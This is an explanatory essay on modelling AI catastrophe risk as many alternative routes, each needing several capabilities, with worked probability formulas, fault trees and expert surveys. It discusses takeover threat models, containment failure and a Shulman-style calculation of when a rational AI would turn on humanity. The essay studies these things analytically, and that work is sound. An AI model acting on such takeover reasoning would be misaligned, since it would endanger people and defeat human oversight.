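# AI catastrophe by many routes that each need several capabilities: how the overall risk behaves

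## What does it mean for catastrophe to have many routes that each need several capabilities?

An AI catastrophe is harm on a global scale that AI systems bring about, either by acting against people's interests or by helping someone who means to do harm. One common threshold for catastrophe is ten million deaths, which Kaj Sotala uses in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). People who study the subject usually describe several routes to catastrophe, including cyberattacks, engineered disease, mass manipulation and the gradual handover of institutions to machines. Most of these would require several capabilities at once. A system that wrote excellent malicious code but could not plan a week ahead, for example, might still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Any one of the routes could be enough, and each has its own set of required capabilities.

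Estimating or reducing the overall risk requires knowing how those requirements combine. A safeguard against one scenario can make another more likely. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) uses access to AI as an example, since some dangers are a reason to restrict the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely. There are still few step-by-step accounts of how a catastrophe might unfold, a gap that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) set out to narrow.

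### Profiles, routes and menus

A *capability profile* lists an AI system's level in each relevant capability, much as a school report gives separate marks for mathematics, French and music. Two pupils with the same average may have no strong subject in common, so the average leaves out most of the information in the report. A profile is *uneven*, or *jagged*, when the system's strongest capabilities are far above its weakest, usually by comparison with people. Researchers disagree about whether unevenness makes a system safer.

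A *route* is one way to catastrophe, described by the capabilities it needs and the minimum level of each, much as a university course might require at least a B in chemistry and at least a C in mathematics. A route is *open* to a system that reaches every minimum and closed otherwise. A system may not take a route that is open to it, just as a qualified applicant may not apply. The *menu* is the full set of alternative routes, any one of which is enough, just as the university might also admit people who pass an entrance exam.

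Logic has words for the ways requirements combine. A *conjunctive* condition needs all the listed items (AND), as when you need both a licence and insurance to drive legally. A *disjunctive* condition needs at least one (OR), as when either the front-door key or the back-door key will get you into the house. *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) opens with a 1951 passage in which the psychologist Clyde Coombs applied both words to bundles of attributes. In what Coombs called conjunctive behaviour, a person must have several attributes, "each to a minimum degree".

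A rule is *compensatory* if more of one thing can offset less of another. For example, if a course mark is the average of an essay and an exam, a strong essay can make up for a poor exam. Under a *non-compensatory* rule, a surplus in one thing can't offset a shortfall in another. Someone who fails the practical part of a driving test fails the whole test, even with full marks in the theory part.

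### AND inside, OR outside

The simplest structure with all these features is (A and B) or (C and D). Suppose a bank will open an account for anyone who brings a passport and a utility bill, or a driving licence and a letter from the tax office. Each pair is conjunctive, and the choice between the pairs is disjunctive. A customer who brings only a passport and a tax letter can't open an account, because the two documents don't complete either pair.

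Much of the argument over whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive comes from looking at different parts of such a formula. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that if a disaster needs several conditions together, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If any one of several conditions is enough, the disaster must be at least as probable as the most probable of them. Adding requirements to a route therefore lowers its probability, while adding routes raises the total. A sceptic who lists everything one plot would require can arrive at a small number, and someone who lists the plots can arrive at a large one, without either making a mistake. The entry also points out that purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models are simplifications, and that a real disaster can mix the two.

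Writers also apply "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" to things other than capabilities. The entry's example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's, in which six conditions must all hold before power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe. Its disjunctive example is *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posting as So8res. It lists what has to go right with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. The state of the world has to permit a good outcome, researchers have to solve the technical problem of aligning the system with human aims, and the organisation that builds it has to behave sensibly. On this view, any one failure is enough for ruin, which Soares put at over 90 percent likely within current lifetimes.

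The alternatives on that list are safety failures, however, and the list does not specify what an AI system would have to be able to do. One commenter, titotal, objected that the model relies on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) does address capabilities, arguing that an AGI skilled in science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, that "individually suffice". If that is right, each route needs only one of these advantages, and lacking the others hardly matters. This claim becomes less plausible the more capabilities each route actually requires.

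Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) names one piece of this structure an *inus condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. His example is a short-circuit that investigators blame for a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But it completed a set of conditions that together sufficed, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. If A is the short-circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler, the full condition for the fire has the form "ABC or DEF or GHI", and so on for every other way the fire could have started. Regularity theories of causation, including Mackie's,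 lost ground after David Lewis criticised them in 1973 (*Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), but only the logical form matters here.

In that form, each capability on a route is an inus condition of being able to cause a catastrophe. Skill at breaking into computers, for example, is not enough by itself, and some routes do not need it, but one route fails without it. Mackie notes that a factor that appears in every alternative is necessary for the result, so if every route needed the same capability, blocking it would stop them all. Mackie also uses the term only when the list of alternatives includes every way the result can come about. Fire investigators can come close to such a list, but nobody has one for AI. An assurance that a system is harmless because it lacks some ability could therefore be wrong if the list omits a route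 that does not need that ability.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala did much to develop the idea that AI risk has this structure, first in blog posts and then in a book chapter. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala responded to critics who said that the case for AI risk depends on every event in a chain occurring: the AI escapes its confinement, becomes powerful enough to take over, and does so quickly and without detection. Sotala took one of these events, AI gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, and described four ways it could happen. Computing hardware might advance ahead of software, so that a new algorithm could run on many cheap machines. Machines might design ever faster machines, or ever more intelligent ones. Or society might gradually hand power to AI through ordinary automation. Since any of these could be enough by itself, blocking one would not keep AI under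 control.

The reply is good but limited, because it adds ways to meet only one condition in the critics' chain, and the AI must still meet the others. The chain and Sotala's alternatives fit in one formula, since "(A or B) and C" is equivalent to "(A and C) or (B and C)". As Sotala noted, the four ways can contribute to one another, so they are not four separate chances.

Sotala's 2018 post considered abilities rather than events. It responded to a two-step argument that Sotala found in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and elsewhere, that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Sotala observed that superintelligence matters in this argument only because it is assumed to include the cognitive abilities that a takeover needs. A system with only those abilities would not be superhuman in every domain, and might look "dumb"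 beside a true superintelligence, but it would be just as worrying. Sotala called these abilities *crucial capabilities*, named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as likely ones, and added that many different combinations, some still unknown, could be equally dangerous. Sotala also used the point to answer a common objection that the fear of superintelligence is confused because intelligence is not a single quantity. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, an AI needs to excel only in the ones that matter for doing harm.

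This reasoning is hard to fault. Requiring superiority in every capability includes requirements that are unnecessary for any route to catastrophe, so dropping them can only enlarge the set of systems to worry about. The reasoning doesn't establish which combinations of capabilities are sufficient, or at what levels, and Sotala did not claim to have a full answer.

Sotala's book chapter, available in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), treats an AI as a catastrophic risk once its offensive ability in some key domain is enough to overcome existing defences. The minimum level of capability therefore rises as defences are strengthened and falls if they are neglected. It also need not be superhuman. The chapter cites the American and Russian nuclear arsenals and the Soviet biological weapons programme as evidence that people of ordinary ability could already have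 caused enormous loss of life. But those people had the backing of states, so the examples support a modest threshold mainly for an AI system with comparable resources or access.

The chapter's diagram joins the crucial capabilities by OR, which suggests that any one of them might be enough. But according to the text, an AI might also need other abilities to make an attack worthwhile, depending on its goals and allies. For example, it might need to be able to rebuild the infrastructure that the attack destroyed. Each alternative may therefore require several capabilities joined by AND.

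One capability can also help a system acquire another. In Sotala's example, a manipulative system might recruit people with the skills it lacks. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of a system that is strong at AI research and might build its own social skills. A system can get around a weakness this way however many routes there are. To separate this from the effect of having many routes, it helps to treat a capability profile as a snapshot of only what the system has acquired so far.

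The difference between an open route and a taken one also has a counterpart in the chapter, which separates the claim that an AI could do great harm from the claim that its values would lead it to. Borrowing a simple model from Carl Shulman, Sotala writes that a rational AI would turn on humanity when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its estimate of the chance of success and U is the value it expects from each outcome. Capability enters mainly through P. An AI that does well out of cooperation may leave an open route alone, and one that expects to be shut down may attempt a route that is closed to it. The number of open routes therefore measures what a system could do and leaves its behaviour to a separate inquiry.

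### An invented menu of three routes

This example uses invented capabilities and numbers, on a scale from 0 to 10, and doesn't describe any real system or threat. Route 1 needs cyber 8 and planning 6. Route 2 needs biology 8 and persuasion 5. Route 3 needs persuasion 8 and planning 7. Planning and persuasion are each a *shared requirement*, a capability that more than one route needs. Together they also form a *blocking set*, a set of capabilities that closes every listed route if all of them are missing.

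The *best-route score* shows how close a system comes to having an open route. For each route, divide the system's level in every required capability by the minimum and keep the worst of these ratios, because the worst shortfall is what closes a route. Then take the highest of the results, because one open route is enough. In symbols,

score = max over routes r of [ min over capabilities c in r of (x_c ÷ m_rc) ],

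where x_c is the system's level in capability c and m_rc is the minimum that route r sets for it. If the score is at least 1, some route is open. For an AI at level 6 in everything, the sums are as follows.

| Route | Ratios of level to minimum | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyber 6/8 = 0.75; planning 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | biology 6/8 = 0.75; persuasion 6/5 = 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | persuasion 6/8 = 0.75; planning 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 0.75 |

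The highest of the three is 0.75, so every route is closed. The figure depends on the scale. Squaring every level and minimum, for example, would change 0.75 to about 0.56. Every route would still be closed, because a system that falls short of a minimum on one scale also falls short on any other scale that keeps the levels in the same order.

No route here lets a surplus in one capability make up for a shortfall in another. A system with cyber 10 and planning 5 has ratios of 1.25 and 0.83 on Route 1, so the route stays closed even though its cyber skill is two points above the minimum. But the formula takes the maximum across routes as well as the minimum within each route, so a system can fail on one route and still succeed on another. A system with no biology loses only Route 2, and enough persuasion and planning would still open Route 3.

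It isn't obvious whether that counts as compensation. Marketing Dictionary's entry on *choice criteria* classifies both the conjunctive and the disjunctive rules that shoppers use as non-compensatory, because good and bad points don't offset each other under either. But a combination of the two can behave quite differently from either one alone. *INUS Conditions and Justification* describes a six-question test on which five right answers show mastery. There are six minimal ways to pass, one for each set of five questions, and none of them allows a mistake on its own five. Yet a pupil who can't answer any one of the questions can still pass by getting the other five right. The test accepts every possible set of five, whereas the invented menu has only three routes. Can a menu with so many gaps still let an AI system's strengths make up for its weaknesses, when no single route does?

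## Which routes and requirements have been proposed?

How the overall risk behaves depends on the actual routes and what each requires. Nobody has published a list that, like the invented example, sets a minimum level for every capability on every route. Researchers have published diagrams of events, lists of contributing factors and surveys about scenarios. Most of these combine AND and OR conditions in some way, but many of the conditions concern people and institutions rather than what an AI system can do.

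### Six conditions and the alternatives beneath them

The most explicit way to lay out the routes and their requirements is a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers use to work out how something like a nuclear plant could fail. The unwanted outcome is at the top, and each layer shows which events would cause the one above, joined by AND if all are needed or OR if any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one type of catastrophe, in which an AI improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people in every respect, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to do enormous harm.

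Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Superintelligence must be achievable through self-improvement, and someone must create the starting system, or *seed AI*. Containment must fail, and so must people's attempts to give the AI safe goals. The AI must also not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

The tree has an OR beneath the AND at the top, because a seed AI could be a new design, a software copy of a human brain, or something else, and any of these would meet the condition. The brain-copying option has another AND beneath it, because it would require scanning the brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model.

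Like Sotala's four ways of gaining a decisive advantage, the alternatives lower down help to meet only one of the conditions at the top. If the chance that self-improvement can lead to superintelligence were 10 percent, the total probability could not exceed 10 percent, however many designs might serve as a seed.

That limit applies only to the type of catastrophe in the tree. Someone might do great harm with an ordinary AI system rather than a superintelligence, and Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other scenarios could also be harmful. One of their seed AIs is a specialist that is below human level in most respects but talented at coding and AI research. In the tree, it leads to catastrophe only through a system that surpasses people at everything. If Sotala is right about crucial capabilities, that requirement is too strong.

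Barrett and Baum could not always tell whether a junction needed an AND gate or an OR gate. They listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, and openness to correction while it does so. If any one measure is enough to make the AI safe, this defence fails only when all four fail, but if the AI needs all four, the defence fails when any one does. They marked the junction "AND/OR?" and suggested that modellers could give each possibility a probability. As an illustration, if each measure independently had a 50 percent chance of failing, the defence would fail about 6 percent of the time if one working measure were enough, and about 94 percent of the time if all four had to work.

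Their account of containment has a similar problem. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on the AI's growth or the barriers around the resulting superintelligence fail, but then write that both must fail. The second version fits the rest of the model better, because a superintelligence has to exist before it can escape.

### Several pathways without a common checklist

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the subject into four pathways: autonomous misalignment (an AI pursuing aims that its designers did not intend), harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competitive pressure to deploy AI. Each pathway has its own function, which lists factors that may contribute. All four functions include capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards. The function for misuse also includes how harmful the user's purpose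 is, the one for organisational failure includes how vulnerable the organisation is, and the one for competition includes how strong the pressure is. Only the function for autonomous misalignment includes autonomy, persistence (the ability to keep operating) and strategic competence.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject multiplying all the factors together for every case, although it would be simpler, because a zero on any factor would make the whole score zero. Persistence is not always necessary, since a single action can have lasting effects even if the AI system stops straight afterwards. Direct access to tools is not always necessary either, since a system without it can still cause harm through people who act on what it tells them. Multiplication amounts to one large AND, requiring every factor, but a factor that is essential to one route may be irrelevant to another.

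They sketch a different formula for the score of a single pathway. With only two factors, z₁ and z₂, it is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₁₂z₁z₂)),

where the b's are weights and the last term allows the factors to reinforce each other. They have not calibrated the formula and offer it only as an illustration. Unlike the rule for a route in the invented menu, it can be compensatory. Set b₀ to −4, b₁ and b₂ to 4, and b₁₂ to 0. A system with 1 on one factor and 0 on the other then scores 0.5, and so does a system with 0.5 on both. Multiplying the factors would give the uneven system 0 and the even one 0.25. A modeller's choice of formula can therefore decide whether strengths offset weaknesses before anyone has counted the routes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this curve never quite reaches zero, so a modeller who thinks an outcome impossible without some factor has to justify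 that restriction and add it separately.

The model also does not treat the pathways as independent. Competition can weaken safeguards, organisational failures can give AI systems more access, and a person may misuse an AI system that acts autonomously. The model does not specify how to combine the four scores, so it does not produce a total.

Any such total would also have to be for a specific outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over the future. A list of routes to one of these outcomes can't simply be reused for another. A route to ten million deaths is not necessarily a route to extinction, because the survivors may be able to recover. Disempowerment might not need a disaster, if people gradually handed decisions to machines and lost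 the means of taking them back.

The flow charts in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* trace one example chain for each of six risks, from a hazard through an event to the harm, without probabilities. In several of them the hazard is an AI capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, but the environmental chain starts with energy-intensive data centres and the geopolitical one with a race between countries. A capability profile can't show whether those two routes are open, because they don't depend on what a particular system can do. The paper also points out that some harm comes from AI systems that fail at their tasks. A list of minimum capability levels can't describe these cases, because the harm happens when a system's capability is too low.

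Of the six scenarios, sudden takeover by a superintelligence is perhaps the best known, and it has the vaguest requirements. According to the paper, people who argue for it rarely describe the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default result once such a system exists. The example chain for this risk comes from a work of fiction.

### Two meanings of "disjunctive"

Soares's claim that ruin is disjunctive concerns what humanity must get right, not what an AI system must be able to do. The requirements include a leading organisation having enough time to align its system, its managers being able to tell a real solution from a fake one, and its staff not leaking the technology. On his account, success requires all of these, so failing at any one is enough for ruin.

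How well humanity does on a list of this kind doesn't determine which routes to catastrophe are open to its AI systems. Humanity could fail at everything on Soares's list while its AI systems still lacked the abilities for any route, or get everything right and have AI systems that could take several routes but never do. In Barrett and Baum's tree, many of Soares's failures would fall under the condition that attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. Barrett and Baum include making no attempt, relying on a flawed theory, and implementing a good theory badly under that condition. Any one of these failures would be enough to meet it, but a catastrophe would also require the tree's other conditions.

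Even as an argument about safety failures, the list can't show that ruin is likely just by being long. Soares accepts that the items are correlated, because a society competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. Suppose three things must go right and each has a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, all three go right 12.5 percent of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the figure is 50 percent, and adding a fourth item of the same kind would not lower it. Soares's pessimism therefore rests on a low opinion of humanity's competence, which a reader could dispute while accepting every item on the list.

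### How researchers have divided the probability

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett approached 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. They collected the answers in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. These were a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that had learned to seek influence, AIs that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people cared about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse, with a further option for anything else.

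The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. (Medians, unlike averages, need not add up to 100.) Most researchers had strong preferences, so the similar medians do not mean that they thought the five about equally likely. 64 percent gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less, but every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one researcher. Respondents were not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

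How the scenarios are grouped also affects how the results look. Three of the five involve misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. Listed separately, each of these seems about as likely as war or misuse, but the median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50 percent. One of the organisers acknowledged in a reply to a comment that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

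*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that there are still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' judgements of 24 AI risks, but the categories overlap. For example, AI assistance with a biological weapon could fall under both "Weapons & Cyberattacks" and "Dangerous capabilities". Two experts who rated the same risk may also have had different causal pathways in mind. Such ratings can help rank concerns, but they can't show how a total probability divides among separate routes.

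### How many routes are there?

Adding a plan to a list doesn't always add danger. In the invented menu, Route 1 needs cyber 8 and planning 6. Suppose someone adds a Route 4 that needs cyber 9, planning 7 and persuasion 4. Any system that meets Route 4's requirements also meets Route 1's, so adding Route 4 doesn't change which systems have an open route. The same is true of adding a plan that differs from an existing one only in its date or target and needs identical capabilities.

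Engineers typically remove such duplicates by reducing a fault tree to its *minimal cut sets*, the combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event but would not be if any one event were removed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes these sets as a way to identify the critical paths to failure. Route 4 would disappear from a reduced list because Route 1 makes it redundant, but the list's contents would still depend on how finely the modeller had divided events.

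Barrett and Baum's tree has seven ways to arrive at a seed AI, six ways for limits on its growth to fail, and two ways for a superintelligence to be free of containment. If one of each is necessary, there are 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 combinations, all of which also need the same six conditions at the top of the tree. The part of the tree about safe goals adds 30 boxes, because it crosses three approaches to safety with five kinds of failure and two periods of time. Dividing time into three periods instead of two would make 45 boxes without increasing the risk.

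An analyst who splits a scenario into variants should divide its probability among them. If a plan has a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, and the analyst instead gives each of three variants a 10 percent chance and treats them as independent, the total rises to 27 percent. Merging scenarios can also mislead. A single entry for "misuse" obscures that preventing AI from helping with biological weapons would not prevent it from helping with cyberattacks.

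How finely to divide the routes therefore depends on the purpose. Separating routes that need different capabilities is enough to find out whether a given AI system has an open route. Separating routes that different defences would stop, even if they need the same capabilities, also helps when deciding which safeguards to build.

### Missing routes and impossible ones

Modellers can count only the routes they have thought of. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current risk models may effectively give lower bounds, because any scenarios they leave out can only add to the risk. A lower bound is still useful for finding the most important pathways or comparing safeguards, but much less so for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. They add that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity,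 which has well-established ways of classifying attacks, and is harder to achieve for loss of control, which has no historical cases to draw on.

Lists of routes often include a catch-all category for those they don't name. Barrett and Baum include boxes for other kinds of seed AI and other kinds of failure, and in the 2020 survey "other scenarios" had a higher median than any named scenario. A catch-all makes a list formally complete, but it specifies no requirements that a system could be checked against.

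The catch-all may also include outcomes that don't behave like routes. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wrote the Windows on Theory post, describes several families of bad outcome and guesses that, if AI does turn out badly, the most likely is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event or cause stands out. Several incomplete routes might then add up to a disaster, whereas on a menu a catastrophe requires at least one complete route. The best-route score would not capture this because it keeps only the result for the best route.

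An opposite worry is that some of the listed routes might never work. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because easier coding helps them fix bugs and keep systems up to date, but is less sure about the balance between attack and defence for biological weapons. Attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons require more than knowledge, since attackers must also obtain materials, manufacture the weapons and distribute them, all without detection. If a route needs something that no AI system can supply, a list that includes only capabilities will make the route look possible when it is not. Including impossible routes may well raise someone's estimate of the risk without raising the risk itself.

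For the same reason, a model with missing scenarios gives a lower bound only if it does not overestimate the risk from the scenarios it includes. Omitting real routes makes an estimate too low, including impossible ones makes it too high, and the two errors might not cancel out.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure meant to reduce both errors, modelled on American terrorism insurance. In that system, the government gives insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack, down to the street corner and the wind direction, and requires them to estimate what it would cost them. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Repeating the exercise would gradually reduce the number of events that no one has imagined. It should also restrain excessive pessimism,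 since people can give a vague fear a high probability that would be hard to defend once someone had written down every step. Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that the procedure would ever uncover everything that could go wrong.

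## How does overall risk change as routes are added?

The length of a list of routes does not by itself determine the overall risk, even if the list is complete and has no duplicates or impossible entries. Another route adds to the risk only if it might be open when all the others are closed. The added risk is easiest to calculate when every route has the same number of requirements, and the requirements are equally hard to meet and independent of one another.

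### The simplest case

Let p be the chance that an AI system meets any one requirement, k the number of requirements on each route, and m the number of routes. Suppose that no two routes share a requirement. Each requirement is like a coin that has to land heads. A route with five requirements is open when all five coins land heads, and ten such routes are like ten people who each toss five coins.

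A system meets all k requirements on a given route with probability p^k, so the route is closed with probability 1 − p^k. All m routes are closed with probability (1 − p^k)^m. In every other case at least one is open, so

chance of an open route = 1 − (1 − p^k)^m.

With five requirements and p at 0.5, a single route has a 1 in 32 chance of being open, or about 3 percent. With ten routes, the chance that at least one is open is 27 percent, and with a hundred it is 96 percent. Each new route adds less than the one before, because it is more likely that another route is already open. The tenth adds 2.3 percentage points and the hundredth adds about 0.1.

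The formula also gives the value of p at which there is an even chance that at least one route is open. This value is 0.87 for one route, 0.58 for ten, and 0.37 for a hundred. So with a hundred routes, a system that would fail most of the requirements can still have an even chance of meeting all five on at least one route.

### How many routes is a requirement worth?

The average number of open routes is m × p^k. When this number is small, it is almost the same as the chance that at least one route is open, so we can use it to compare the effects of adding routes and adding requirements. Adding one requirement to every route multiplies the average by p. Offsetting this would take twice as many routes if p is 0.5, and ten times as many if p is 0.1. Halving p divides the average by 2^k, so with five requirements per route, it would take 32 times as many routes to make up for it.

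Biologists have used the same formula to study cancer. *A simple algebraic cancer equation* (Calabrese and Shibata, 2010) treats bowel cancer as the result of one stem cell acquiring a full set of harmful mutations. Each cell corresponds to a route and each mutation to a requirement. Any particular cell is very unlikely to acquire the full set, but the model assumes about 120 million stem cells in a human colon, so the chance that at least one does is much higher.

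Whales apparently don't get far more cancer than people, even though they have about a thousand times as many cells. In *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling*, Caulin, Graham and colleagues (2015) put whale-sized numbers into the equation and found that every blue whale would have bowel cancer by the age of 80. They then looked for changes that would lower the risk to the human level. With six required mutations, a mutation rate 3.2 times lower was enough, because 3.2 to the sixth power is about 1,000. Requiring two more mutations was also enough, and lowered the whale's lifetime risk to 1.5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a person. Nobody knows which solution whales use, if either. Caulin and colleagues did not find that larger mammals have more genes for suppressing tumours.

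For AI, this suggests that making every requirement harder to meet can reduce the overall risk more than removing routes. With ten routes, five requirements each and p at 0.5, the chance of an open route is 27 percent. Closing half of the routes would lower it to 15 percent, while keeping all ten and lowering p to 0.4 would lower it to 10 percent. If improvements in AI raised p to 0.6, the chance would rise to 55 percent.

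The cancer research also gives a reason not to take any single output of the formula too seriously. When Caulin and colleagues used a second model, in which some lines of stem cells die out, the estimated risk fell from 2.5 percent to 0.4 percent for humans and from near certainty to about 25 percent for whales. Both models used the same numbers of cells and required mutations.

### Does the risk climb more steeply?

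Adding routes lowers the value of p at which the risk becomes serious. It might also make the risk rise more abruptly around that value. We can measure this by comparing the values of p at which the chance of an open route reaches 10 percent and 90 percent. The results for routes with five requirements are as follows.

| Routes | p for a 10% chance | p for a 90% chance | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
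| 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.85 |

As routes are added, the climb in overall risk gets steeper if we measure the absolute increase in p needed to cross the window, but more gradual if we measure the percentage increase. To cross it, p has to grow by 55 percent with one route and by 85 percent with a hundred. A claim that more routes make the risk "sharper" therefore means little unless it specifies which measure it uses.

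The ratio also stops growing at about 1.85, however many routes there are. This limit depends on how many requirements each route has. If each had ten instead of five, the limit would be about 1.36.

The same formula appears in *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on searching large collections of documents. A program gives each document a short numerical signature, divides the signature into bands, and picks out any two documents that match completely in at least one band. With 20 bands of five numbers, it picks out 19 percent of pairs that are 40 percent similar and 80 percent of pairs that are 60 percent similar. Programmers can choose where the steep part of this S-shaped curve falls by changing the number and length of the bands, but nobody can choose the number and length of the routes to an AI catastrophe.

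The curve is very flat at the bottom. Engineers call this arrangement a "parallel-of-series" network, and *Generalized Convexity Properties and Shape Based Approximation in Networks Reliability* (Cristescu, Drăgoi and Hoară, 2021) shows that the flatness near zero increases with the number of components in each series. With a hundred routes of five requirements each, the chance that at least one route is open is 0.1 percent when p is 0.1, 3 percent when p is 0.2, 22 percent at 0.3, 64 percent at 0.4 and 96 percent at 0.5. Someone who saw only the first few values could easily conclude that there was little to worry about.

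### Redundant networks

Much of the mathematics here comes from research on electrical relays, which are switches that a current opens or closes. Moore and Shannon (1956) proved in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* that enough relays, connected in the right way, can make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable each relay is.

In the simplest structure from the start of the subject, (A and B) or (C and D), if each of the four relays closes with probability p, the network closes with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². A p of 0.9 gives 0.96, and a p of 0.3 gives 0.17. Replacing each relay with a copy of the whole network changes these results to 0.995 and 0.06. Each further round moves probabilities above about 0.62 towards 1 and lower ones towards 0, so after enough rounds the network behaves almost like a perfect switch.

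It would be a mistake to conclude that a long menu of routes must behave like a perfect switch too. Each round of replacement adds both AND conditions and OR conditions, whereas adding routes of a fixed length adds only alternatives. Moore and Shannon also found a limit on how steep the curve can be, which Schützenberger, in *Processing and Transmission of Information*, restates as

slope² ≤ n × h(1 − h) ÷ (p(1 − p)),

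where n is the number of components and h is the chance that the network closes. At the point where an open route is as likely as not, this allows a slope of up to 3.3 for one route of five requirements, 7.2 for ten routes and 23 for a hundred. The actual slopes are 2.9, 3.1 and 4.7. A menu of a hundred routes therefore has only about a fifth of the steepness that a network of 500 components could have.

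For the overall risk to jump from near 0 to near 1 with a small rise in p, the chance of meeting each requirement, the routes would have to get longer as well as more numerous. Mathematicians use the name "tribes" for a set of equally long routes that share no requirements. Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2014), in *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions*, credit this construction to Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial. *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions* (2012) describes a version in which the number of routes doubles each time every route gains a requirement. As this version grows, the chance that at least one route is open approaches 0 if p is below 0.5 and 1 if p is above 0.5.

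As routes are added, the overall risk rises more steeply with p, the probability that each requirement is met, but this steepening is slow. With 32 routes of five requirements each, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 takes the chance of catastrophe from 28 percent to 93 percent. With 1,024 routes of ten requirements each, it goes from 10 percent to 99.8 percent. According to *Threshold for monotone symmetric properties through a logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, the range of p over which the risk goes from low to high shrinks only in proportion to 1 ÷ log n, where n is the total number of requirements, so halving that range means squaring n. Nobody has proposed close to a thousand separate routes to catastrophe, each with ten requirements of its own.

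In *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory*, Kalai and Mossel (2010) describe more general theorems of this kind, in which rules with many inputs tend to switch sharply from one result to the other, provided that every input plays an equivalent part. That assumption is reasonable for votes in an election but fits AI capabilities poorly, since some routes are harder than others and some capabilities matter more.

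### Can gradual progress become dangerous suddenly?

Critics of AI takeover stories often point out that AI has so far improved gradually, which should give people time to notice a dangerous ability before it is strong enough to matter. A common reply is that steady progress in an underlying skill can cause a sudden change in what the skill achieves. A chess program that gains the same number of rating points every year may lose nearly every game against a certain player for decades, then go from losing most games to winning most in a much shorter time. A sudden change could also happen if catastrophe needs several abilities and the others are already highly developed when the last one arrives.

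The formula supports part of this reply. When several requirements must all hold, the risk stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly, as in the example with a hundred routes. But p is a probability, not a level of skill, so how long the climb takes depends on how p changes as AI improves. The next table shows how many years the chance of an open route would take to rise from 10 to 90 percent under three invented assumptions. The third uses odds, the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening.

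| Growth of p | 1 route | 10 routes | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p rises by 0.05 a year | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| p grows by 10 percent a year | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| the odds of meeting a requirement grow by a third a year | 11.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

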